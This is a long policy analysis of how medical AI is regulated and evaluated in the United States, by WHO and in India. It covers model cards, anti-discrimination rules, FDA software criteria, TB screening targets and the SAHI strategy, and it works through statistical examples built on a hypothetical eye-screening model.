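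Even a complete card would leave out a lot that matters, such as how often clinicians approve requests that the software did not. Nonalgorithmic cites records on Medicare's WISeR program that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. This is not an error rate, because some of these may have been unclear cases that the software rightly passed to a person. Buyers should still want this figure, but a developer cannot supply it before launch because it comes from records of the tool in use.

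A hospital can still demand the 31 attributes in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital chain will probably get them, but a small rural clinic has less bargaining power and is less able to test the tool itself.

### "Reasonable efforts" against discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health-insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, as nearly every hospital does. In 2024 HHS applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes paper flowcharts as well as AI. ONC still relied on this regulation in October 2026, when it argued that model cards were unnecessary.

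Under 45 CFR 92.210, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose input variables measure a protected trait, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds. The duties to identify and mitigate have applied since May 2025.

When HHS issued the regulation, it said that in deciding what was "reasonable" it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. It did not set a numerical threshold. A university hospital with its own data scientists would therefore have to do more than a clinic with two doctors, which might only need to ask the vendor some questions and keep the answers.

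This standard makes sense for a clinic that cannot run its own validation study, but compliance is hard to measure because HHS does not say how far a gap in performance between groups must shrink. If a hospital finds that the eye model detects 92% of cases among white patients and 82% among Black patients, it could ask the vendor to retrain the model, lower the threshold for everyone and accept more false alarms, or have a specialist read more of the photographs. It could also stop using the model, but that might harm both groups if the alternative is no screening at all.

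A larger weakness is that the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs. The eye model receives a photograph and no field for race, so a hospital could reasonably conclude that the duty doesn't cover it. But the model may work worse for one group if few of its training photographs came from that group. Removing a trait from the inputs does not remove bias, as researchers found with a care-management algorithm that used past health costs to estimate medical need. Some hospitals in California's inquiry had removed race from their data but reported no internal check on whether such changes perpetuated bias.

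The general ban still covers a tool that discriminates without using a protected trait, but no one can act on the gap until someone measures it. The company's urban-rural gap would probably matter under Section 1557 only if the rural patients were mostly from one ethnic group.

Some harmful tools fall outside the regulation because they do not support clinical decisions. The California letter describes a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could double-book their slots. The model led to more double-booking for poor and marginalized patients. HHS excluded patient scheduling from the regulation, although the wider ban in Section 1557 may still apply. California's attorney general has also advised that such double-booking could violate state law.

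ONC's reliance on this regulation is awkward because a hospital needs to know a model's inputs to identify the tools that use protected traits, and the model card listed those inputs. California warned that compliance would become much harder without the card. HHS also considers what the developer told the hospital when judging whether the hospital's efforts were reasonable, so a hospital could find it easier to defend modest efforts if its vendor disclosed less.

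### Which software FDA regulates

FDA has more power over a developer than ONC does, because it can keep a medical device off the market. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out parts of the legal test. To escape regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

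1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or similar equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

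The eye model fails the first criterion because it analyzes photographs of the retina, so it is a device even if a doctor carefully checks its answers. According to the CITI Program, which trains research staff, software that advises patients directly is also generally a device.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to apply to machine learning. If a program recommends a drug based on a published guideline, a doctor can look up the guideline. If a model combines 80 measurements and estimates that a patient has a 74% risk of sepsis, the doctor can't check that estimate from a list of the measurements. The developer could supply validation results and the factors that contributed most, which would help the doctor decide how far to trust the model in general, but it is debatable whether this amounts to reviewing the basis for one patient's score.

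FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Covington, critics of the 2022 version had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote. FDA now plans to ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Sometimes only one option is medically sensible, and it makes no sense to have developers add others just to avoid regulation. But a doctor who sees one option may accept it more quickly than a doctor who has to choose among three.

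FDA has eased enforcement without changing the law, so it could return to a stricter policy later. The agency issued the revision without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes of this size.

The FDA revision makes the loss of the model card more serious. AMIA warned in February that disclosure mattered more once FDA had narrowed its oversight. A risk score that an electronic health record company builds from patient data may now need neither FDA review nor a model card. The main federal safeguard left for such tools is Section 1557, which binds the hospital but not the company.

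### What evidence FDA expects

Many AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The eye model would have to be about as safe and effective as an earlier device, so the standard depends heavily on how good that device is. FDA has set more specific conditions for some types of device, including eye-screening software.

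*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, describes the evidence FDA would like to see for AI-enabled devices. Guidance does not bind companies, but ignoring it can slow a review. The draft covers a device's whole life, from collecting training data to monitoring after sale. It recommends that companies test on data independent of their development data, explain how they established the correct diagnoses, and report the uncertainty around each result. It also recommends separate results for relevant subgroups, which may include groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity, clinical site or type of equipment.

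The draft is much more demanding than HTI-1. The eye-screening company would have to justify its choice of statistics and patients to a reviewer who can ask for more. If the reviewer asked for results by clinical site, they could reveal the low sensitivity in rural clinics. But the draft sets no maximum performance gap between subgroups, so FDA could refuse the device, ask for more rural data or accept a warning on the label, depending on how it weighed the missed cases against the benefit of screening more people.

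On 7 January 2026, FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Companies must still show that their devices are safe and effective, but they now have less official guidance on how to do so.

The public sees only part of the evidence. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined FDA's published summaries for 130 AI devices. Only 17 reported that the company had considered performance in demographic subgroups, and 93 did not report a test at more than one site. FDA may have seen results that it did not publish, and the summaries predate the 2025 draft. Still, a hospital would have learned little from most of the summaries about whether a device would work for its own patients.

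### Pass marks for future updates

An AI developer may want to retrain its model often, and a new FDA review for each important change would be slow, so Congress allowed predetermined change control plans in 2022. The developer describes its intended changes when it applies for authorization. If FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

In its final guidance on these plans for AI, issued in December 2024, FDA asks for three parts. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make. It sets out a protocol for each one, covering the data, retraining, tests and acceptance criteria. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might interact. If an updated model misses an acceptance criterion, the company cannot release it under the plan.

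Suppose the eye-screening company plans to retrain its model for a new camera. It reserves a test set of 1,000 people with the disease and 9,000 without, and promises that the 95% confidence intervals will lie entirely above 87% for sensitivity and 83% for specificity. The new version detects 905 of the 1,000 cases and correctly clears 7,560 of the 9,000 healthy people. It passes both tests, with a sensitivity of 90.5% (interval about 88.7% to 92.3%) and a specificity of 84% (interval about 83.2% to 84.8%).

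But if 200 of the people with the disease live in rural areas, the new version might detect 150 of them where the old one detected 156. Rural sensitivity would fall from 78% to 75% while overall sensitivity rose. The developer could release the new version under a plan with no rural criterion, but not under one that required rural sensitivity of at least 78%, even though a difference of six patients could easily be chance.

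The company should compare every update with the original model. If a plan allowed each update to be two points worse than the version before it, five updates could take sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. The company should also limit how often it uses the same test set, because if it tries 20 retrained models, one may pass by luck.

A good change control plan is the closest thing in these HHS rules to a measurable test, because it can set the statistic, the data and the pass mark before anyone knows the result. Checking is the weakest part, since FDA reviews the plan but the company normally runs the later tests itself. The company also proposes the pass marks, and two companies with similar products could get different ones.

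### The request for information and after

In December 2025, the month it proposed HTI-5, HHS also published a request for information asking the public how regulation, payment policy and research could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The request imposed no duties. FDA released its revised decision-support guidance within weeks, before the comment period had ended, so the revision was almost certainly not a response to the comments.

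FDA is still considering how to regulate generative AI, which produces text or images. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reported that the agency published a paper in August 2026 on the technology's "unique risks" and its promise for patient care, and asked for feedback. A chatbot can answer the same question in many ways, so a developer cannot summarize its errors with one sensitivity figure, as is possible for the eye model.

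Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb thinks the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. These centers have the patient records to test a model thoroughly, but they would be testing models they built themselves.

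## World Health Organization guidance

WHO advises governments and cannot bind developers. Its advice starts to matter to a developer when an organization that can impose requirements adopts it, for example when a health ministry copies a recommendation into law or a hospital writes it into a contract. WHO no longer advises the United States as a member state, because the country's withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

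WHO has some commercial influence through its prequalification program, which assesses medical products. UN agencies and many poorer countries consult the resulting lists when they choose what to buy, so a company that doesn't apply may lose those customers, even though it breaks no rule. Most of WHO's writing on AI is not tied to a program like this.

### The six principles of 2021

The 20 experts WHO consulted reached consensus on the six principles. WHO meant the principles for governments, companies and researchers. The UN's telecommunications agency later endorsed the same six in a document that does not cover mandatory provisions (ITU, 2022).

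| Principle | What WHO asks of a developer | What a measurable test would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Protect autonomy | Leave people in control of medical decisions, protect privacy and obtain valid consent | A way to tell whether clinicians really control the decision |
| Promote well-being, safety and the public interest | Meet regulators' requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy in a well-defined use | The requirements themselves |
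| Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Publish or document enough information before designing or deploying the system | Which facts are enough, and for which readers |
| Foster responsibility and accountability | Make sure that trained people use the system in suitable conditions, and that people it harms can seek redress | Who answers for which error |
| Ensure inclusiveness and equity | Design for the widest suitable use, whatever a person's age, sex, income, ethnicity or abilities | The groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap |
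| Promote responsive and sustainable AI | Keep assessing the system in actual use, save energy and help workers adapt | How often to assess, and how large a decline matters |

The safety principle refers developers to national regulators. It therefore adds little to companies' existing obligations in countries with a strict device regulator, and requires very little of them elsewhere.

Equity is harder to assess because WHO doesn't specify which comparison to use. A critic could call the eye model's 15-point gap between urban and rural patients a failure, and the company could reply that rural patients gained more than urban patients because the model brought screening to villages that had no eye specialist. Both could be right. A health ministry could settle the matter by setting a maximum gap or by comparing rural patients with how they fared before the model arrived.

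The principles can also conflict. A hospital that wants to compare the model's results across ethnic groups has to record its patients' ethnicity, and some patients will reasonably see that as a threat to their privacy.

### Guidance for general-purpose models

WHO issued its guidance on large multi-modal models in January 2024, and its publication list, *Artificial intelligence*, dates the reissue to 25 March 2025. These models accept several kinds of input, such as text and scans, and can attempt tasks that nobody trained them to do. When WHO wrote the guidance, the FDA had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks.

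WHO divides responsibility among three parties. The "developer" trains the general model, the "provider" adapts it for a particular use, and the "deployer" uses the adapted model in its work. This meaning of "developer" is narrower than the usual one, which includes companies that adapt a model. One organization can fill all three roles, as when a national health system trains a model and uses it in its own hospitals.

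Suppose a large technology company trains a general model, a smaller firm adapts it to draft discharge letters, and a hospital buys the product. One letter omits a patient's drug allergy. The technology company may have trained the model on poor data, the smaller firm may never have tested its letters for omissions, and the hospital may have given doctors ten seconds to approve each one. Nobody can fix all three problems alone, because the technology company doesn't know how the hospital works and the hospital can't see the training data.

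WHO therefore makes separate recommendations for each stage. Some of them name things that an outsider could check.

| Stage | Checkable recommendations | What WHO leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the general model | Data protection impact assessments; disclosure of training data; early registration of algorithms; audits during early development | What an audit must measure |
| Providing a health product based on it | Approval by a regulator; proof of performance; published impact assessments that third parties have audited | How well the product must perform |
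| Deploying the product | Independent audits after release; clear warnings about known risks and errors; training for health workers | When a hospital must stop using the product |

Governments would have to turn most of these into law. For the second stage, WHO asks them to require impact assessments by law, demand access to source code and input data, and ban experimental use outside trials. These measures go well beyond what the US government asks of its own agencies.

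A published third-party audit is much better than a developer's private assurance, but its value depends on what the auditor does. If an auditor reads 300 of the hospital's letters and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, the upper end of a 95% interval. For a hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year, that could mean 200 serious errors. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 letters and find none.

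An audit's result can also go out of date. WHO warns that these models' outputs may change over time and that people may use the models in ways nobody anticipated. If the technology company updates its model in June, an audit from March covers a version the hospital no longer uses.

WHO also wants governments to mandate outcomes such as predictability, interpretability and "corrigibility", which roughly means that people can correct the system. Checking these is harder than checking whether an audit took place. Interpretability has no agreed unit of measurement, and two auditors could disagree about whether a model's explanation of a diagnosis was good enough.

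Some errors will occur despite precautions, so WHO discusses who should pay for the harm. Governments could presume that the model caused the injury, so that patients would not have to prove how the software went wrong. They could go further and adopt strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless. WHO concedes that this might discourage the use of more sophisticated models, and also suggests no-fault compensation funds. A fund would pay patients faster, but companies would have less reason to prevent errors unless those with more errors paid more into it.

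### Evidence for AI medical devices

Two other WHO documents deal with how to show that a medical AI system works. The first, *Generating Evidence for Artificial Intelligence Based Medical Devices* (2021), is a framework for developers and researchers. It covers training, validation and evaluation, using cervical cancer screening as its worked example.

Cervical screening shows how easily a study can go wrong. Software can examine a photograph of the cervix for changes that might become cancer, and a biopsy can show whether it was right. But doctors normally take biopsies only from women with suspicious findings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 women have precancerous changes and the software flags 40 of them. If only flagged women have biopsies, nobody learns of the other ten, and the software seems to have found every case when its true sensitivity is 80%. A sound study would also examine a random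 sample of the women the software cleared.

Study design matters at every stage. A developer usually starts with stored images, which are cheap but may come from patients whose disease was obvious. A prospective study enrolls patients as they arrive, so it includes the blurred photographs and borderline cases that make diagnosis difficult in real clinics. Neither design can show whether the software makes patients healthier. To test that, researchers could randomly assign some clinics to use the software and compare their patients with those at other clinics. Few developers will want to pay for such a trial if a regulator accepts weaker evidence.

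WHO wrote the second document, *Regulatory Considerations on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2023), mainly for regulators. Citeline's *WHO Calls For Countries To Regulate Use Of AI In Medicine* reported that WHO wanted governments to introduce "robust legal and regulatory frameworks". Among other subjects, the WHO document covers intended use, meaning what a product does, who uses it and for which patients. The eye-screening company might state that its model detects disease in adults with diabetes, from photographs taken with a named camera, so that a nurse can decide whom to refer. A regulator could then object if the company had tested the model only on photographs taken by specialists.

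The document also distinguishes analytical validation from clinical validation. Analytical validation checks whether the software reliably turns its input into accurate output. Clinical validation checks whether that output serves its purpose for the intended patients in real care.

A model can do well on the first and badly on the second. Suppose nurses photograph 1,000 people who have the eye disease, and the software cannot read 150 of the pictures. It detects 765 of the remaining 850 cases, a sensitivity of 90%. If the clinic sends the other 150 people home, the service has found only 765 of the 1,000 cases, or 76.5%, although the company could still truthfully advertise 90%.

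WHO suggests that regulators require stronger evidence for riskier tools, with randomized trials for the riskiest and prospective testing in real clinics for many others. It also asks developers to consider whether their data are good enough for the intended purpose, and to check before release that the system doesn't amplify biases or errors. This advice is sensible, but neither WHO document specifies how many cases an eye-screening tool, for example, may miss.

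### Tuberculosis, where WHO uses numbers

WHO is much more specific about tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial infection that mostly attacks the lungs. An estimated 10.8 million people fell ill with TB in 2023, but health services diagnosed only 8.2 million. Health workers use chest X-rays to look for TB because many people who have it show no symptoms, but many places lack staff trained to read the X-rays.

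Software can read the images. Like the eye model, it scores each one, and people whose images score above a chosen threshold then have a laboratory test. A false alarm therefore causes an unnecessary test and some worry, but should not lead straight to treatment.

WHO (2021) recommended that such software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

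WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains how its expert group reached that view. The group reviewed three independent evaluations of three products, without knowing which brand was which. The evaluators set each product's threshold so that it detected 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB, then compared its specificity with that of human X-ray readers in the same studies. Methodological problems prevented WHO from pooling the results, so it gave them as ranges. WHO (2024) repeats those ranges in a draft specification for manufacturers.

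| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening people at risk | Human | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Screening people at risk | Software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Triage of people seeking care | Human | 89–96% | 36–63% |
| Triage of people seeking care | Software | 90–91% | 25–79% |

The expert group concluded that software and people differed little. That is plausible, but overlapping ranges are weak evidence for it, because the ranges could overlap even if the software was somewhat worse than the human readers in every setting. The software's narrow range for sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks, because the evaluators chose the thresholds after seeing the results. A new clinic doesn't know in advance which threshold will detect 90% of its cases. In its draft, WHO acknowledges this and expects sensitivity to fall in practice.

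The human readers in these studies may have been better than the general practitioners who read X-rays in many clinics, so the software might compare more favorably in ordinary use. But a doctor might notice lung problems other than TB, which the software could not report.

### How much worse may new software be?

The 2021 recommendation also covers other brands if external validation shows that they are "not inferior" to the three the group reviewed. Someone applying this has to decide how much worse a brand can perform and still count as not inferior. WHO uses margins of 10 to 20 percentage points between software and human readers in its draft specification of what a company would have to show for prequalification.

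These margins are generous. If radiologists detect 90% of TB cases, a company using the 10-point margin has to show that its software very probably detects more than 80%, or more than 70% with the 20-point margin. Among 1,000 people with TB, software performing at these limits would miss 100 or 200 more than the radiologists.

The draft is much stricter about evidence. Companies must test on data they did not use for training, from at least two of WHO's world regions, and compare the software with a panel of at least three radiologists. They should include enough people from important groups, such as people living with HIV and people who have had TB, to estimate performance in each group. WHO prefers prospective studies but allows well-designed studies of stored images to supplement them.

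WHO's minimum sample sizes for studies of TB-detection software rest on inconsistent assumptions. For a study that selects people with and without TB, WHO recommends at least 760 people with the disease and more than 1,500 without it. For a screening study in a population where 2% have TB, it recommends more than 15,350 people. Both figures assume that radiologists detect 90% of cases and that software is acceptable if it is less than 10 percentage points less sensitive than they are. But the figure of 760 allows for a true difference of five points, which WHO considers more realistic, while 15,350 allows for only one point. With a five-point difference, the screening study would need 41,900 people. A company that followed the 15,350 figure could run an expensive study and still have too few TB cases to show that its software was acceptable, even if it was.

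### The six approved products

By 2024 the three original products had new versions and many competitors had appeared, so WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for a new evaluation. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND) tested the products on its validation platform, and WHO's advisers considered the results in January 2025. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a European patient group's reprint of the announcement, reports that six products met WHO's performance standards for people aged 15 and over. WHO's full policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), gives separate results for screening in communities and in health facilities.

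This is the nearest WHO comes to a complete measurable test for AI. The test measured named quantities on a common set of X-rays, had an outside body run the software, and set a standard for the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by a WHO staff member, reports that most of the images on FIND's platform come from low- and middle-income countries. That makes the test more relevant to the places where most TB patients live.

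A clinic that buys an approved product still has to choose the threshold. *Beyond overall accuracy*, an October 2026 article, notes that WHO set no universal threshold in either 2021 or 2025. Scars from earlier TB can cause false positives, and HIV can make TB look unusual on an X-ray, so a threshold that works well in one district may work poorly in another. A 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, helps programs set their own thresholds.

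A program's budget also affects its choice of threshold. If it screens 5,000 people and can afford 500 laboratory tests, it may have to choose a threshold that flags no more than 10% of them, even if a lower one would find more cases. Nguyen and colleagues report that WHO advises programs to choose a sensitivity target first, then run a short local study to see whether their threshold meets it and how many laboratory tests will follow. They also argue for repeating the study after a substantial software update.

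### Targets for future tests

In August 2025, WHO (2025) announced new target product profiles for TB screening, replacing those of 2014. A target product profile describes the product that health services need, so that companies know what to build. WHO's guidance on general-purpose models recommends that governments issue such profiles for AI. The TB profiles cover every technology, from X-ray software to breath tests, and WHO does not plan a separate one for software.

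WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) sets minimal and optimal targets for three kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Minimal sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough to use alone | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| Sensitive, for use with a second screening test | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| Less sensitive but highly specific, for places that existing tests do not reach | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |

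WHO derived these figures from a model of the whole screening process. Screening and laboratory testing together should find at least 60% of the people with TB, and about 5% of those sent for a laboratory test should have the disease. WHO assumed that 1% of the population has TB for the minimal targets and 0.25% for the optimal ones.

In a group of 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB, a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 90 of the people with TB and 1,980 of the 9,900 without it. The laboratory would then have 2,070 people to test, of whom 4.3% have TB. That is slightly under the 5% goal, probably because WHO rounded its targets. A specificity of about 83% would meet the goal.

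A test with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags only 258 people, 60 of whom have TB. WHO estimates that the laboratory would confirm about 50 cases, compared with 80 for the more sensitive test. The more sensitive test finds 30 more cases but requires 1,812 more laboratory tests, about 60 for each extra case. That may be worth the money in a city with a good laboratory. WHO made an exception to its 60% goal for the less sensitive test because a cheap, portable test could reach people who now get no screening.

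WHO calls these targets "indicative rather than absolute", and a manufacturer can trade some accuracy for a lower price or a faster result. The three X-ray products behind the 2021 recommendation would all have missed the 80% minimum specificity for screening, since none exceeded 66%. WHO recommended them because they did about as well as people. A product can therefore miss WHO's targets and still be better than what a clinic has.

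In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection*, Scott and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the software did not meet WHO's earlier target of more than 90% sensitivity and more than 70% specificity in community screening, and that it did worse in some subgroups. They still concluded that a strategy adapted to local conditions could save money, though it would find fewer cases.

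### Why TB allows numbers

X-ray software for TB looks for one disease and only has to decide who needs a laboratory test. Evaluators can compare its results with laboratory tests that grow the bacteria or detect their genetic material, which are more reliable than another doctor's opinion. WHO also knows roughly the consequences of each kind of error, because a false alarm uses up a laboratory test and a missed case leaves someone ill and possibly infectious. WHO was therefore able to derive a specificity of 80% from a public health goal.

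A general-purpose chatbot has none of these advantages. It might explain a diagnosis and also draft a referral, and no laboratory test can measure how good an explanation is. WHO could set a figure for one of those tasks, such as the share of referrals that omit an important fact, but it would need a separate figure for each task and some agreement about which facts are important.

Even for TB, the reference test is imperfect. Many healthy-looking people cannot cough up sputum for a laboratory test, so evaluators sometimes have to combine laboratory results with doctors' judgement. The same software could then score differently in two studies that defined TB differently.

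The eye model is much more like the TB software than the chatbot. It screens for one disease and selects patients for referral, and a specialist's examination can show whether it was right. A health ministry could use WHO's method to set targets for the model, starting from the number of specialist appointments available and the share of cases the ministry wanted to find.

### Objections to the guidance

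WHO writes its general guidance for countries with very different laws and health systems, and a company could endorse all six principles without changing its product. The TB work shows that WHO can be more specific. It doesn't do the same for other well-defined tasks, probably partly because of cost, since each one needs experts, a model of the screening process and a large set of test images.

Another objection is that the guidance asks too much of poorer countries. A ministry that struggles to inspect pharmacies is unlikely to review a foreign company's source code or find independent auditors for its impact assessments. Shared evaluation would help these countries more than adding duties. When FIND tests X-ray software and WHO publishes the result, a small country can use the result without building its own laboratory, although it still has to check the software's threshold locally.

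WHO arguably also asks too much of harmless products. It wants ethical and human rights standards to apply to general-purpose models in health care whatever their risk or benefit. The argument for this is that a patient's privacy deserves protection even when the software only books appointments. But if a government also required the same audits for a booking tool as for a diagnostic one, it would waste auditors' time and might drive away useful small companies. It would be better to apply the basic rights everywhere and match the amount of testing to the risk.

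Parts of the guidance are also out of date. In January 2024, WHO wrote that nobody had yet proved whether these models could do a wide range of tasks, but their ability to do so is no longer seriously in doubt. WHO promised updates for this reason. Its division of responsibility among the three parties has lasted better, because a hospital still controls things that a technology company doesn't, however capable the model is.

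WHO's caution can also harm patients. UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance* describes a WHO/Europe report on an online dialogue held in late 2025 with participants from 105 countries. The report concluded that responsible progress should be measured by readiness to govern AI rather than by speed of deployment. That is a fair warning to a ministry that wants to buy software it cannot supervise. But health services failed to diagnose an estimated 2.6 million people with TB in 2023, and a ministry that waits for perfect governance before using approved X-ray software will leave some of them untreated.

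### Newer publications

In June 2026, WHO published a discussion paper, *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (WHO, 2026), on how AI affects the way governments define health problems, design policy options and assess results. The paper fills a gap, because most guidance on medical AI concerns patient care. If a ministry asks a chatbot to summarize the evidence on eye screening and the summary leaves out studies of rural clinics, the ministry may buy the wrong system for the whole country, even if every hospital later tests that system properly. Because it is a discussion paper, it places no duties on ministries or developers.

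WHO has also worked with ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization on guidelines for companies and researchers developing health AI. The three agencies launched them at an AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*.

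## India's principles, health strategy and testing schemes

India has much of what it needs for a measurable test of medical AI, but the parts are spread across several bodies. In SAHI, the health ministry names sensible quantities to measure. The drug regulator can refuse a company a licence to sell its product. BODH, the new benchmarking platform, can test a model on patient data that the developer never sees. The ministry has not yet set the metrics or pass marks.

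It also has limited power to impose them. India's states are responsible for health, and private providers deliver most care, as the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare acknowledges in SAHI. A central strategy can do little more than advise unless it rests on a national law, such as the one on medical devices.

### From NITI Aayog's principles to the seven sutras

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, picked healthcare as a priority sector in its 2018 national AI strategy. In 2021 it published seven principles for responsible AI: safety and reliability, equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the protection of positive human values. The principles were not binding, and they overlap heavily with the six that WHO published the same year.

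In July 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed a committee to draft a new framework, which came out that November as the AI Governance Guidelines. The Press Information Bureau's government summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists the committee's seven principles, or "sutras" (Sanskrit for short rules). Privacy no longer has its own principle, but India had passed a data protection law in 2023, which protects patients better than a principle could. The committee also added "innovation over restraint", which had no equivalent on NITI Aayog's list.

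The health ministry took over all seven sutras in SAHI three months later, but changed some of the wording.

| Sutra | General version, November 2025 | Health version, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is the foundation | Build trust in the technology, its makers, its supervisors and its users | Build trust across the whole value chain |
| People first | People keep meaningful control "wherever possible" | People "must always remain in control" |
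| Innovation over restraint | Encourage adoption; other things being equal, prefer responsible innovation to caution | The same preference, without the call to encourage adoption |
| Fairness and equity | Avoid bias, particularly against marginalized communities | Reduce health inequities |
| Accountability | Assign it by function, risk of harm and due diligence | People answer for what the AI does, according to their function |
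| Understandable by design | Explain the system to users and regulators as far as is technically feasible | Design systems that their users can understand |
| Safety, resilience and sustainability | Add safeguards, detect anomalies and save resources | Be safe, scientifically sound and dependable in real conditions |

The health version is stricter about human control, and perhaps too strict. The eye-screening model clears 7,750 of 10,000 people. If a clinic sends them home based only on the model's result, it is hard to say that a person controlled each decision. But the clinic loses most of the model's benefit if a specialist has to check all 7,750 photographs. The wording "wherever possible" is weaker, but a clinic could comply with it.

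Neither version has legal force, and the Press Information Bureau's summary states that India's current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". The general guidelines conclude that existing laws can deal with many AI risks. They recommend reviewing those laws for gaps, setting up a national database of AI incidents, and publishing common standards on subjects including fairness.

### Innovation over restraint

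The full sentence reads, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." It applies only when other considerations are equal, so a developer can't use it to justify skipping a test.

The best argument for it is that many Indian patients have no good alternative to the software. IMPRI's *SAHI and BODH*, a student's critique for an Indian policy institute, reports about one doctor for every 1,000 people, with specialists scarcer in villages than in cities. A rural district might have 10,000 diabetic residents, 1,000 of whom have the eye disease, and enough specialists to examine 2,000 people a year. If the specialists examine 2,000 people at random, they find about 200 cases. If the model screens everyone first, with its rural sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 85%, it flags 780 people with the disease and 1,350 without it. The specialists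 can examine 2,000 of these 2,130 people and find about 730 cases. Waiting a year for a better model would therefore mean about 530 fewer diagnoses.

But other things are rarely equal. In a town where specialists already examine 9,000 of the 10,000, they find about 900 cases, and replacing them with the same model would reduce that to 780. Officials can't apply the principle until someone has measured both the model and the care it would replace. Two options can also look equal only because nobody has compared them. This is most likely for rural and marginalized patients, for whom data are scarce, and an official who then favors innovation is risking their health.

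Sunil Kumar Barnwal, who chaired the SAHI committee and runs the National Health Authority (NHA), seems to share this worry. According to Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026), he said that AI demands the most responsibility in healthcare, because mistakes there put trust and lives at risk, rather than money as in finance. He wants developers to validate their systems in India before large-scale use, since disease patterns and medical practice differ from those abroad. This would restrain developers considerably, so it fits the sutra only if "responsible" innovation includes measurement.

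### What SAHI recommends

The health ministry formed the committee on 8 January 2026 and launched the strategy on 17 February. The committee's 13 members included the head of the drug regulator, a WHO regional adviser and a Google executive. They made 32 recommendations, covering governance, data, staff training, research and the market for health AI.

The committee wants each tool's risk level to determine how much evidence the developer needs, how closely people must supervise the tool, and how often someone should re-evaluate it. A tool that advises doctors on treatment might face strict oversight, while one that handles paperwork might face very little.

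The strategy's section on evidence comes closer to a measurable test than anything in the US federal memorandum on agencies' own AI.

| Subject | What the committee recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Classify tools by likely harm, considering their clinical use, autonomy, scale and effect on patients | The number of tiers and the boundaries between them |
| Reference standard | Compare the tool with a suitable reference standard or with current best practice | Which comparison to use for which disease |
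| Sensitivity and specificity | Assess both in light of the intended use | The pass marks and the sample size |
| Subgroup analysis | Look for bias across populations and care settings | Which groups to compare, and the largest acceptable gap |
| Prospective validation | Test higher-risk tools more rigorously, on patients as they arrive | Which tools count as higher-risk |
| Model drift | Assess the risk before deployment and monitor performance afterward | How often to measure, and what decline should lead to withdrawal |

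Because SAHI includes the words "care settings", a developer who followed it would have to compare the eye-screening model's results in city hospitals and village clinics, and would probably find the 15-point gap.

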